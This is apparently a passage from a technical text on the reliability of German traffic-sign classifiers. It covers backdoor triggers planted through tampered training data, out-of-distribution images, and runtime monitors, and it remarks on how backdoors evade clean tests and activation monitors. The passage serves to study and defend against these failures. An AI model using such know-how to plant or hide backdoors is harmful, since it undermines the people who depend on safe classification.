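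The effect on a test score is easy to calculate. Let a be the network's accuracy on clean images, b its accuracy on images with the trigger, and q the share of test images that contain the trigger. Then:

test accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × b

In a clean test set, q is zero, so the score equals a whether b is 99% or 0%. A larger clean test set would give a better estimate of a but no information about b.

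In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues planted a trigger, a small white square, in a network trained on GTSRB. The tampered network classified about 96.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 96.8% for the same design trained on untampered data. When they added the square to the images, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer about 97% of the time. The difference in clean accuracy amounts to about 40 test images, slightly more than a single physical sign contributes. A buyer who receives only the tampered network would not have the untampered network's score for comparison.

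*Neural Cleanse* also describes a way to look for unknown triggers. For each class, a program searches for the smallest mark that makes the network assign almost any image to that class. Every class has such a mark, because even untampered networks have adversarial weaknesses. But the mark for the attacker's class tends to be unusually small, since the network has learned to respond to it. This method exposed the tampered GTSRB network. It is less reliable if the trigger is large or affects only one kind of sign, because the attacker's class then stands out less from the other 42.

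In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect from the model's answers. Without the attacker's secret key, finding even one input on which the tampered and original models differ would be infeasible. The trigger in this proof depends on exact input values, so it would probably fail on a real road, where distance, angle and light change. A sticker-like trigger can still work in those conditions, but it is easier to find.

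Manufacturers can make tampering harder by controlling who can change the training data and by checking the labels. Anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit 80" will see the error, but GTSRB has tens of thousands of training images, and altering a small share of them may be enough to plant a trigger. A manufacturer that buys a finished network without its training data cannot check the labels.

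## Images at and beyond the edge of the training data

A classifier can also misread a sign that nobody has tampered with, because the picture is unlike those it trained on. Engineers often call such a picture an edge case, a term that covers three different situations:

- The image is close to a decision boundary, so a small change would alter the answer.
- The image is in a thinly sampled part of the training data, which contains few similar pictures.
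- The image is outside the conditions or classes that the training data covers, which makes it an *out-of-distribution input*.

An image can be at one of these edges and not at the others. A distant, blurred "speed limit 30" in daylight may be very close to the boundary with 80, but GTSRB has plenty of similar pictures, since a third of the training images show speed limits. The sign that ends all earlier limits, a white disc with black diagonal lines, is rare, and the training set shows only eight such signs, but a sharp photograph of one may still be far from any boundary. The German "no stopping" sign, a blue disc with a red rim and a red cross, is not among the 43 classes. A GTSRB classifier has to assign it to one of them anyway, and may keep assigning it to the same one even if the picture changes a good deal.

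These cases also need different remedies. A closer view will usually make the blurred 30 readable, and more training pictures will help the system recognize the rare sign. For the "no stopping" sign, the system needs either a new class or a way to assign no class.

Zhao and colleagues measured how well networks classify rare signs in their worldwide collection. ResNet50 classified 92.6% of all test images correctly, but only 83.8% of those in classes with fewer than 40 test images. These classes also have few training images, because every class has the same ratio of the two. On pictures smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, where digits blur and more images are presumably close to a boundary, its accuracy was 87.7%. Rarity therefore reduced this network's accuracy more than low resolution did. CLIP, which had already been trained on captioned pictures of all kinds, lost only a little over two percentage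 points in each case.

### What GTSRB leaves out

The way the organisers filmed and selected the signs determines what is missing from the dataset.

| How they collected the images | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Daytime drives only | Night, and signs lit by headlights |
| Drives in March, October and November | Summer sun and foliage, and most snow |
| One camera | Other lenses, sensors and mounting heights |
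| German roads in 2010 | Other countries' signs, and German designs introduced since |
| At least nine usable tracks per class | 27 rare classes |
| At least 30 images per track | Signs visible only briefly |
| Every image shows one of the 43 signs | Advertisements and other objects that resemble signs |

Under the 30-image rule, a sign filmed at 25 frames a second had to be in view for at least 1.2 seconds. A car on a country road at 100 km/h covers 33 metres in that time, so a sign that a hedge hides until the last 30 metres is not in GTSRB. Automatic recognition would be most useful for such briefly visible signs, because drivers have the least time to read them. Together, the rules on tracks and classes removed 28% of the signs that the organisers had filmed.

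The test set has the same gaps as the training set, because the organisers divided the selected signs between the two at random. A classifier that misread every sign at night could still score 100%. Suppose a classifier gets 99.5% right by day and 60% at night, and a car passes one sign in five at night. Its accuracy on the road would be 0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.6%. As with planted triggers, a larger test set of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

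### A change of light

Researchers can measure how much a missing condition lowers accuracy by deliberately leaving it out of the training data. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) did this with GTSRB's ten largest classes by dividing the images into dark and bright ones, then training networks on one kind and testing them on the other. With standard training, the networks classified only about 50% of the test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

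The dark images probably show signs in shade, against the light or in dull weather. Robey describes them as taken at night, but the organisers filmed only by day. The drop in accuracy therefore occurred within the range of lighting that GTSRB covers. An ordinary GTSRB classifier should do much better on the same images, because its training set includes both bright and dark images. Real night pictures differ more from the training data than these do, and the experiment did not measure accuracy on them.

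Training against small perturbations is unlikely to help with such a shift. Darkening all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.25 produces a change with a Euclidean norm of 13.9, while the harmful changes that Sutton and colleagues found in GTSRB images averaged less than 2. But a change in lighting is much simpler than an arbitrary change of that size, because a few numbers can describe it.

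Robey's method makes use of this simplicity. First, a separate network learns from dark and bright examples how to repaint a picture in different lighting. Let G(x, δ) be the image x repainted with the lighting setting δ. The classifier's weights w then have to minimise

average over the training images of [ max over δ of error(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

where y is the correct label. For each training image, the program looks for the lighting in which the classifier does worst, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error there. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ with a small δ, as explained in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the earlier paper behind this part of Robey's work.

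Networks trained in this way scored 10 to 20 points higher on the unfamiliar lighting but still misread roughly a third of the images. The method also needs examples of the new lighting before it can learn to imitate it, so it can prepare a classifier for night driving if somebody has filmed at night, but not for a condition that nobody anticipated.

### Weather, blur and a synthetic copy of GTSRB

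Temel, Kwon and colleagues built *CURE-TSR* (2017) to test how severe bad weather and other defects can get before a classifier fails. It contains more than two million sign pictures, with defects such as snow, rain, haze and a dirty lens in five grades of severity. They found the largest losses in accuracy where the defect destroyed or displaced fine detail, which is what distinguishes a 30 from an 80.

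Rendering signs on a computer gives testers even more control. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) produced 105,500 pictures of 211 German signs, 500 for each. The first 43 classes are the same as in GTSRB, and the dataset includes some signs that Germany introduced only in 2020. A neural network trained on photographs of more than 200 worn signs added dirt and fading. A simulator then placed each sign in one of 327 photographed surroundings, some at night, and added tree shadows, lens flare, noise and up to ten pixels of motion blur.

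The researchers trained the same network design on different datasets and tested each network on all of them. CATERED is an older synthetic set made with a driving simulator.

| Trained on | Tested on GTSRB | Tested on Synset | Tested on CATERED |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.9% | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| Synset | 98.3% | 99.5% | 84.4% |
| CATERED | 76.4% | 50.0% | 86.1% |

The network trained on GTSRB misread about one image in 1,000 from the GTSRB test set and more than one in ten from Synset. Its accuracy was two points lower still on Synset images made with a faster rendering method. The main reason is probably that Synset covers most of what is in GTSRB and a good deal that is not. Unrealistic graphics are less likely to be the main cause, because they should also have hurt the network trained only on synthetic Synset images, which read 98.3% of the real GTSRB photographs correctly.

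The class mix accounts for part of the drop. Synset has the same number of pictures of each sign, so classes that are rare in GTSRB count for more. "Speed limit 20" makes up 0.5% of the GTSRB test images and 2.3% of the shared Synset classes, and a network trained on GTSRB has learned it from only seven physical signs. Sielemann and colleagues also warn that synthetic pictures must meet a much higher standard for testing than for training, because a test result should predict performance on real roads. The 89.4% is therefore good evidence of a weakness but a poor estimate of accuracy on the road.

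A second experiment varied only the motion blur and used a statistical test to certify how often a smaller network trained on GTSRB was right. The certified level was 90% without blur, 88% with moderate blur and 84% with strong blur. The decline is gradual, with no obvious breaking point, so a limit on tolerable blur would have to come from a safety requirement.

### Signs from other countries

Zhao and colleagues tested how well networks recognize signs from regions missing from their training data. For each of nine national datasets, they removed all training pictures from that part of the world and retrained their 19 models. Accuracy on GTSRB ranged from 90.1% to 95.0%. The range was much wider for Polish signs, from 84.6% for ResNet50 to 97.2% for CLIP.

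The two best models on the Polish signs, CLIP and the chat model LLaVA, both connect pictures with words. This may help if some of the signs look unfamiliar but have descriptive names. Zhao and colleagues caution that these models also differ from the others in design and earlier training data, so the use of language may not be the cause. The use of language did not help with the German signs, on which LLaVA scored lowest of all 19 models.

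These tests are fairly lenient because the training data still included signs from many other countries, some with very similar designs. A classifier trained on GTSRB alone learns only from German signs. Some kinds of sign used abroad also have no counterpart among its 43 classes, and its accuracy on those would be zero.

### Relying on the background

A network may also fail in new places because it has learned the scenery along with the sign. Deer warnings usually stand beside woods and fields, so a network could rely partly on green surroundings and do worse when the sign stands in front of a wall.

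In the blur experiment with Synset, Sielemann and colleagues also estimated which parts of the picture the network relied on. They used Kernel SHAP, which hides different patches of the image to calculate how much each contributes to the answer. The sign itself accounted for 74% of the positive contributions without blur, 63% with moderate blur and 58% with strong blur. Some of this decline may be an effect of the measurement, because blur spreads the sign beyond its original outline, and the part outside may count as background.

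Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, directly tested whether reliance on the background does harm. They rendered 82 kinds of sign in a "correlated" version, with each sign in the setting (town or countryside) where German traffic rules make it most likely, and an "uncorrelated" version with random surroundings. They made each version with three ranges of camera angle and trained three network designs on every set.

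Networks trained on correlated pictures mostly did rely more on the background. For the largest network and frontal views, the sign's share of the contributions was 63.3%, compared with 65.9% after training on random surroundings. The effect on accuracy was tiny:

| Largest network, frontal views | Tested on likely surroundings | Tested on random surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on likely surroundings | 99.89% | 99.80% |
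| Trained on random surroundings | 99.88% | 99.83% |

The first network's accuracy fell by 0.09 percentage points when the surroundings no longer matched the signs. The second network, which had no link between signs and surroundings to learn, lost 0.05 points on the same pictures, so they were slightly harder for both. Having learned the link therefore accounts for only about 0.04 points of the first network's loss, or some 20 of the 49,200 test images.

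A network can also legitimately use the background to find a sign's outline. When Sielemann and colleagues trained a network on triangular signs alone, it had only one shape to deal with and no longer needed to find the outline. The sign's share of the network's attention for those signs rose from about 58% to 66%. They conclude that attention to the background is not in itself a fault.

This is reassuring for large and varied training sets, but less so for GTSRB's rare classes. The synthetic sets had 500 training pictures of each sign, and the training and test pictures drew their backgrounds from the same 140 scenes. In GTSRB, the training pictures of "speed limit 20" come from seven places, with 30 frames from each. A network could learn much more about those seven backgrounds than about the scenes in the experiment, and the official test has only two other signs of this class on which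 to check the result.

### From selected pictures to continuous video

Selecting which images to include can make a test easier even when the camera, the roads and the weather stay the same. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) compared still pictures of Indian road signs at night with the videos they came from. The stills left out frames with severe glare or motion blur. In the videos, the researchers labelled every visible sign in 50,732 frames, except those too small to make out.

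Three recent systems that both find and classify signs did worse on video than on still images. The main score, *mean average precision*, is higher when a system draws boxes that overlap the signs well and labels them correctly. It fell from 90.0% to 60.5% for the first system, from 90.8% to 70.5% for the second and from 94.5% to 65.7% for the third. The third system was the best on stills but only the second best on video, so a buyer who relied on the stills would have missed the best system for video. The videos included the drives that had supplied the training pictures, which if anything should have made them easier than a new journey.

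This problem should be smaller in GTSRB because the organisers kept blurred frames. But they removed all the short tracks. A drop of 20 to 30 points shows how much results can depend on which images are left out.

Mishra and colleagues also built their own system and tested it on one video in each of four conditions. Its classifier had been trained on night-time photographs of 41 kinds of Indian sign.

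| Condition | Detection score | Signs found and labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dense city traffic | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Rain | 61.2% | 68.6% |
| Rural road without street lights | 56.6% | 62.1% |
| Unfamiliar signs | 59.4% | 37.1% |

On the dark rural road, the system missed many signs but labelled those it found fairly well. In the video of unfamiliar signs, it found many of them but labelled them incorrectly. That video mixed known signs in unusual shapes, materials or lettering with kinds of sign absent from the classifier's training data. The researchers did not report separate results for the two groups. More training images could fix errors in the first group, but a classifier limited to its 41 classes cannot correctly name a sign from the second.

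The system had low confidence in some of these errors. It labelled two unfamiliar direction boards "direction" with only 50% and 52% confidence, but gave a large decorative board the same label with 89% confidence. The decorative board was not a traffic sign, but it was blue and rectangular and carried text, like the direction signs in the training data. A rule that discards answers below 60% confidence would have removed the labels for the two direction boards but kept the one for the decorative board.

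Combining frames makes such a mistake last longer. The system fixes a label once at least three of the last five readings agree with an average confidence above 60%, and then changes it only if another label has clearly higher confidence. In city traffic, this raised accuracy by 10.6 points because it suppressed brief errors. The same rule would keep labeling the decorative board "direction" as long as it stayed in view.

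The 37.1% figure is rough because it comes from a single video with 2,181 sign appearances but far fewer physical signs. Night was also the normal condition for this classifier, so the results don't show how a network trained on GTSRB's daytime pictures would do in the dark.

### Why the training data has no clear border

If developers could draw a border around the training data, a car could treat its classification of any image outside it as unreliable. A natural candidate is the *convex hull*, the set of all blends of the training images. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For an image inside the hull, a classifier would only have to interpolate between known examples.

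The idea fails in high dimensions because almost every new image is outside the hull. If images vary independently in d directions, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a new image is typically about √d from the centre. The distance that each training image extends in the direction of the new one is a single value from the same bell curve, and the largest of 39,209 such values is usually about 4.2. If √d is greater than that, no training image extends as far as the new one in that direction, and neither does any blend of them.

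With 3,072 directions, the new image is at a distance of about 55, far beyond the 4.2 that the training images reach. With only 20 directions, the distance, √d, is about 4.5, which is still more than 4.2. With 100 directions, it would take roughly 10²³ training images for one of them to reach far enough, and the new image might still be outside the hull.

Real pixels do not vary independently, so d should be smaller than the number of colour values. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun tested real image collections in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) and concluded that new samples almost never fall inside the hull above about 100 dimensions. The best networks classify more than 99% of GTSRB's test images correctly even though nearly all of those images are probably outside the hull, so being outside it is not a sign of danger.

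Images inside the convex hull of the training data are not necessarily safe to classify either. An equal blend of two training images, one of a stop sign and one of a "speed limit 80" sign, is inside the hull by definition, but it has no correct label.

One reply is to keep the idea of closeness but measure it differently, because distances between pixel values are a poor guide to what a sign means. In a 32 × 32 picture of a 30 km/h sign, turning the 3 into an 8 might take a change of 0.8 in all three colours of ten pixels, which has a Euclidean norm of 4.4. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 has a norm of 5.5, so a slightly brighter 30 counts as further from the original than an 80.

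The later layers of a trained network describe an image with fewer numbers, called *learned features*. In the small network from the first section, these are the 128 values just before the final scores. Training pushes these values to depend on digits and icons rather than on brightness, so the distance from a new image to the nearest training images is more informative in this space than in pixels. This is still a matter of degree, and the convex hull isn't useful here either, because Balestriero and colleagues found that new images mostly fell outside it in the learned features as well.

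Learned features can also fail to separate unfamiliar images from the training data, because the network keeps whatever helps to tell its known classes apart and may discard the rest. If being blue, rectangular and covered in text is enough to identify a direction sign among 41 classes, a decorative board with those properties can lie very close to the real direction signs in feature space. Its distance from the training data would then be small for the same reason that the network's confidence was high.

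### Equal scores, different failures

Chance partly determines which features a network learns. A German stop sign is red, has eight sides and carries the word "STOP". In daylight photographs these clues nearly always appear together, so a network could rely on any one of them and classify the test images perfectly. A network that relies on red would fail at dusk, when the colour fades, and one that relies on the outline would fail if snow covered the edges. These networks would score about the same on the test set, because it contains hardly any stop signs with one clue missing.

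D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other inputs. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of the same network on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the images. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their scores varied far more on some altered pictures, especially pixelated ones.

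The results from Zhao and colleagues include a similar case among models with different designs. ResNeXt50 is a convolutional network, and SimMIM is a network that first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Their scores and LLaVA's were within 0.03 points of each other on the normal test.

| Model | Normal test | Rarest classes | Polish signs, region left out | German signs, region left out |
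|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt50 | 94.03% | 85.30% | 85.63% | 94.47% |
| SimMIM | 94.03% | 87.06% | 88.08% | 94.26% |
| LLaVA | 94.06% | 86.55% | 95.72% | 90.09% |

LLaVA led by almost eight points on the Polish signs and trailed by more than four on the German ones. The normal test did not reveal either difference, and no single ranking would be right for both countries. The gaps are probably larger than those between copies of one network that differ only in their random starting points, because these models differ in many other ways.

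Some shifts in the data do not reveal differences between models with equal scores. In the background experiment, three copies of each network were trained from different random starts. For the largest network with frontal views, the copies' scores had a standard deviation of no more than 0.02 points, whether or not the surroundings matched the signs. The copies evidently learned much the same thing when the data was ample and the shift was mild.

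A developer can look for underspecification by training several copies of a model and comparing them on dark pictures, blurred pictures and pictures of foreign signs, as well as on the normal test. If the copies disagree, the normal score is a poor basis for choosing between them. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the copies share training data and can all fail on the same pictures.

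## Detecting images the classifier should not judge

Comparing copies of a network before release can reveal kinds of image it classifies unreliably, but a car also has to detect such images while driving. A *runtime monitor* runs alongside the classifier and checks whether each answer should be relied on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, contrasts this with checking a system in advance for every possible input. A monitor checks only the current input and raises an alarm when safety may be at risk. At best, it replaces a wrong answer with no answer, so it does not make the classifier more accurate.

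### Why the classifier's confidence is not enough

The simplest monitor rejects every answer with a confidence below some limit, such as 60%. This needs no extra network, but the softmax formula uses only the differences between the 43 raw scores and discards how high they are, which the monitor needs. If one class has a raw score of 8 and the other 42 have 0, the confidence is 98.6%. If the scores are −2 and −10, which may mean that no class fits well, the confidence is still 98.6%. The German "no stopping" sign, which has no class in GTSRB, can therefore get a confident answer if it resembles one class more than the others. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) points out that networks can even be wrong with 100% confidence.

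A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Softmax values are often too high, even for wrong classes (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020, *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*). A common correction, *temperature scaling*, divides all raw scores by a number T before applying the softmax. With T = 2, a confidence of 98.6% can drop to 57%, while the chosen class stays the same. Developers choose T on a validation set, so the correction is only reliable for images like those in that set.

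Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful for rejecting answers. A classifier that is right 99.46% of the time and reports 99.46% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### The price of an alarm

A monitor can fail either by rejecting a correct answer (a *false alarm*) or by accepting a wrong one (a *missed alarm*).

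Suppose a car's classifier reads 10,000 signs and gets 54 wrong, which is the winning committee's error rate. Suppose also that a monitor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right | 9,747 | 199 |
| Classifier is wrong | 11 | 43 |

The error rate among accepted answers falls from 0.54% to 0.11%. But 199 of the 242 alarms, or 82%, are false, because correct answers far outnumber errors. The GTSRB organisers filmed about 240 signs an hour. At that rate, the car would raise about five false alarms an hour and act on a wrong answer about once every four hours.

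The monitor prevents 43 errors but makes 242 rejections, so it is worth using if an undetected error does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a rejection. That is plausible for a car that sets its speed by the signs. For a dashboard display, five false alarms an hour might be worse than the occasional wrong number, since drivers tend to switch off systems that bother them.

#### What the car can do next

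The consequences of rejecting an image depend on what the car does instead of using the classifier's answer. If the sign is still some way off, the car can wait for a closer view. It can also take the speed limit from its map, show the limit with a question mark as the EU rules require for an assumed value, or ask the driver to take over. A car with no attentive driver may have to slow down until it has a reliable reading.

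Ignoring a sign whose image the monitor rejects is not a safe default. If the monitor rejects a correctly read stop sign and the car then ignores it, the false alarm creates the danger. The cautious response to a possible stop sign is to prepare to stop. When a speed limit is uncertain, the cautious response may be to stop accelerating, since braking suddenly to the lowest plausible limit could cause a rear-end collision.

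### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper uses the conditions in which the camera took a picture to estimate the chance that the classifier is wrong about it. Kläs and Sembach introduced the method in 2019 at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, with traffic signs as their example. The wrapper adds two checks to the classifier without using its internal workings.

The scope check tests whether the car is where its developers meant it to be used. For a classifier trained on German signs, it can compare the car's GPS position with the German border. The quality check uses a rain sensor or a separate network to measure conditions that make signs harder to read, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree then assigns the image to a group with similar conditions through a series of questions, such as "Is it raining heavily?" and "Is there strong motion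 blur?" The wrapper reports an upper limit on the error rate for that group, based on labelled images that the developers did not use to build the tree.

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) explains why this estimate is separate from the classifier. Knowing that a picture has low resolution helps to predict whether a network will be wrong, but does not help the network recognise the object. In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give the example of a classifier that reports "speed limit 50" in three situations. The wrapper's upper limit on the chance of an error is 0.2% in one situation, 1.7% in another and 100% in the third, which means that the car should not rely on the third answer.

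The upper limits depend heavily on the number of test images in each group. In their GTSRB experiment, Groß and colleagues required at least 200 images per group and a confidence level of 99.9%. If the classifier gets every image right in a group of 200, the limit is still 3.4%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Reaching a limit of 0.2% at the same confidence level would require about 3,450 independent images without an error.

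The experiment used nine simulated problems, including backlight and a steamed-up lens. The single-image wrapper almost never understated the error rate of a group, but it was much less successful at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.0661. Giving every image the average error rate of 7.89% would have scored 0.0726, so using information about the conditions improved the score by only 9%.

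This result concerns only the quality check, because the researchers left out the scope check when all the test images were within the intended conditions. A GPS check would catch a trip to Poland, but not a new German sign design, because the car would still be in Germany. The quality check can also miss problems that its designers did not think to measure. If no question in the tree concerns stickers, the wrapper may estimate a very low chance of error for a stickered sign in good weather.

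Decision trees also make uncertainty estimates jump abruptly. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) give the example of an object whose estimate can change greatly when its distance goes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, because the tree puts it in a different group. They tested five smoother methods on simulated pedestrians. Averaging many trees was the most promising, but engineers found the result harder to interpret than a single tree's, which matters when they have to justify an alarm.

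### SafeML

SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares a batch of recent images with the training data without using the correct labels. During development, the system stores the distribution of each feature in the training data, such as one of the values that the network computes just before its final scores. In use, it calculates the same distributions for the recent images and measures how far they are from the stored ones.

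One such measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Let F(x) be the share of values that are no greater than x. Then

distance = largest value of |F_training(x) − F_recent(x)|

If 40% of the training values and 75% of the recent ones are below 0.3, the distance is at least 0.35. SafeML averages the distances over all features and compares the result with a threshold. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes a workflow in which a result slightly above the threshold makes the system collect more images. A result far above it triggers a stronger response, such as calling a human operator.

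Researchers tested SafeML on a GTSRB network with 99.73% accuracy, which made too few errors for a useful test. They therefore left one class out of the training, which reduced the accuracy to 97.5%. Most errors then came from the missing class, and a suitable threshold completely separated groups of misclassified images from groups of correctly classified ones. Detection is harder in a car because there is no record of which answers are wrong, so the images cannot be sorted into these groups beforehand.

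#### A test with mixed batches

In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues mixed images that the network had classified correctly and incorrectly in batches of 50. They used images with simulated fog and frost to fit a curve that converts the distance into an expected error rate, and rejected a batch if that rate exceeded 50%. The table shows the results for the Cramér–von Mises distance, which measures the gaps between the distributions along their whole length. A "bad" batch is one in which the network got more than half of the images wrong. The totals are calculated from the published counts.

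| Simulated problems | Bad batches | Caught | Missed | Other batches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Frost and snow | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Motion blur and poor focus | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

With unfamiliar problems, the monitor raised more false alarms but did not miss more bad batches. False alarms are the safer error, but each test had only eight bad batches, too few to be sure of the pattern. The limit is also very lenient. Under the researchers' definition, the monitor would be right to accept a batch in which 20 of 50 signs were misread, although a car that misread that many would be dangerous.

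With the limit lowered to an error rate of 40%, the same monitor rejected 125 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 23 bad ones. The older method, which uses fixed thresholds, did much worse. Depending on the distance measure, its results ranged from rejecting nothing and missing 104 bad batches to rejecting 517 batches, 353 of them wrongly. The published counts imply different totals of bad batches for the two methods, so the comparison is only rough.

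Images that clearly aren't traffic signs are easy to detect. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) reports estimated error rates between 0 and 0.112 for ten batches of GTSRB images, and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of house numbers from Google Street View.

A single strange image can change the share F(x) in a batch of 50 by at most 0.02, so one decorative board among 49 ordinary signs will probably go unnoticed. Filling a batch with 50 different signs also takes about 12 minutes at 240 signs an hour. The camera could record 50 frames of one sign in two seconds, but a batch with only one kind of sign differs from the full training set even when nothing is wrong.

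*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a version of SafeML for GTSRB that compares each image with training samples of the class the network has chosen, and uses the result in a probabilistic model of the whole system's safety. When SafeML is applied to batches of images, it is better suited to detecting slow changes, such as a lens getting dirtier or a trip to a region with different signs, than to checking individual classifications.

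### Monitors of internal activations

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) examines the neurons inside the network. In many networks, each neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, so it is either on or off. Neurons in the late layers respond to complex features, and their on-off pattern roughly describes what the network has detected.

After training, the researchers run the training images through the network again. For each class, they store every pattern that a correctly classified image produces. If the network later classifies a new image as a stop sign but the image's pattern is not among those stored for stop signs, the monitor raises an alarm.

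Accepting only exact matches would cause too many false alarms, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions. The number of differing positions is the *Hamming distance*. For example, 10110 and 10011 have a Hamming distance of 2. If the tolerance is 2 and the first pattern is stored, the monitor accepts the second.

For GTSRB, the team built a monitor for stop signs only. It tracked the 21 of 84 neurons in a late layer that most influenced the "stop" score. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images, which gives the following counts.

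| Tolerance | Alarms | Of which real errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only two of the eight detected errors. At 3, the loosest setting, more than half of the alarms were real, a far better ratio than in the invented example above. But the paper doesn't give the total number of errors in the sample, so the share that the monitor missed is unknown. If the sample consists of whole tracks, it also covers only eight physical signs.

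When the monitor reports an unfamiliar pattern, the method guarantees only that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within the tolerance. The classifier's answer may still be right, and it may be wrong even when the pattern is familiar. A planted trigger would probably get past the monitor, because the tampered training images would have added their own patterns to the stored set.

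On-off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron responds. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a variant that stores each neuron's smallest and largest values in training. If a neuron never exceeded 3 in training and now outputs 7, this variant raises an alarm, while an on-off monitor would record "on" in both cases.

#### Checking the answer against the design of the sign

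A newer method relies on facts about road signs that the classifier may not have used. A stop sign is red and has eight sides, so a prediction of "stop" for a round blue sign must be wrong. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) reports a GTSRB test with separate networks to predict class, colour and shape. The detector checks how consistent the three predictions are.

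A simple version reached an AUROC above 86%. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. At 86%, the detector ranks about one pair in seven wrongly, and any threshold that catches most unfamiliar images will probably reject many familiar ones. The rules also wouldn't flag the decorative board from the Indian test, because it was blue and rectangular, as a direction sign should be.

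### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of one. Its guarantee is that the set will contain the right label with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. The method has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled *calibration images* that the network did not use in training.
2. Give each one a *nonconformity score*, which is higher the less the image resembles others with its label. One option is its distance from the centre of its own class in the learned features, divided by the distance from the nearest other class centre.
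3. For a new image, calculate this score for each of the 43 possible labels. The *p-value* of a label is the share of calibration images with a score at least as high.
4. Keep every label with a p-value of at least ε, the error rate that the developer is willing to allow.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration images. For a new image, 300 of them score at least as high as the label "60" and 5 score at least as high as "80", so the p-values are 0.3 for "60" and 0.005 for "80". With ε = 0.01, the set contains only "60", and with ε = 0.001 it contains both.

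The guarantee works because, for a new image of the same kind as the calibration images, the true label's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of scores, so the chance that it falls among the most unusual 1% is about 1%. This holds for any network and any scoring rule, although a poor rule produces sets too large to be useful.

*Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) describes a monitor that computes a set of possible labels for each image, based on an allowed error rate. For a German 60 sign, the set was 50, 60 and 80 at allowed error rates between 0.1% and 0.4%, 50 and 60 between 0.4% and 0.6%, and 60 alone from 0.6%. The monitor accepts an answer if the set has exactly one label and rejects it if there are several. An empty set means that no label fits well, which may indicate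 an out-of-distribution input.

The next table shows results from the 2020 experiment, in which the network had a test accuracy of 96.5%. A set counts as an error if it does not include the correct label.

| Nonconformity score based on | Errors at ε = 1% | Several labels | Errors at ε = 2% | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in learned features | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
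| Class centres in learned features | 1.2% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Gap between softmax values | 0.9% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Nearest neighbours in raw pixels | 0% | 100% | 1.8% | 76.5% |

The error rates match the targets closely, but the number of alarms depends on the score. With raw pixels and ε = 1%, the monitor rejected every image, so it made no errors but was useless.

A stricter target does not always reduce accepted mistakes. In one of the 2021 tests, setting ε to 0.3% was enough to leave no image with several labels, and the correct label was missing from 0.3% of the sets. Raising ε to 2% increased that share to 2.1%. Sets can only shrink as ε grows, so the additional errors must all be sets that became empty. The monitor discarded correct answers because ε was higher than necessary.

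#### What the guarantee leaves out

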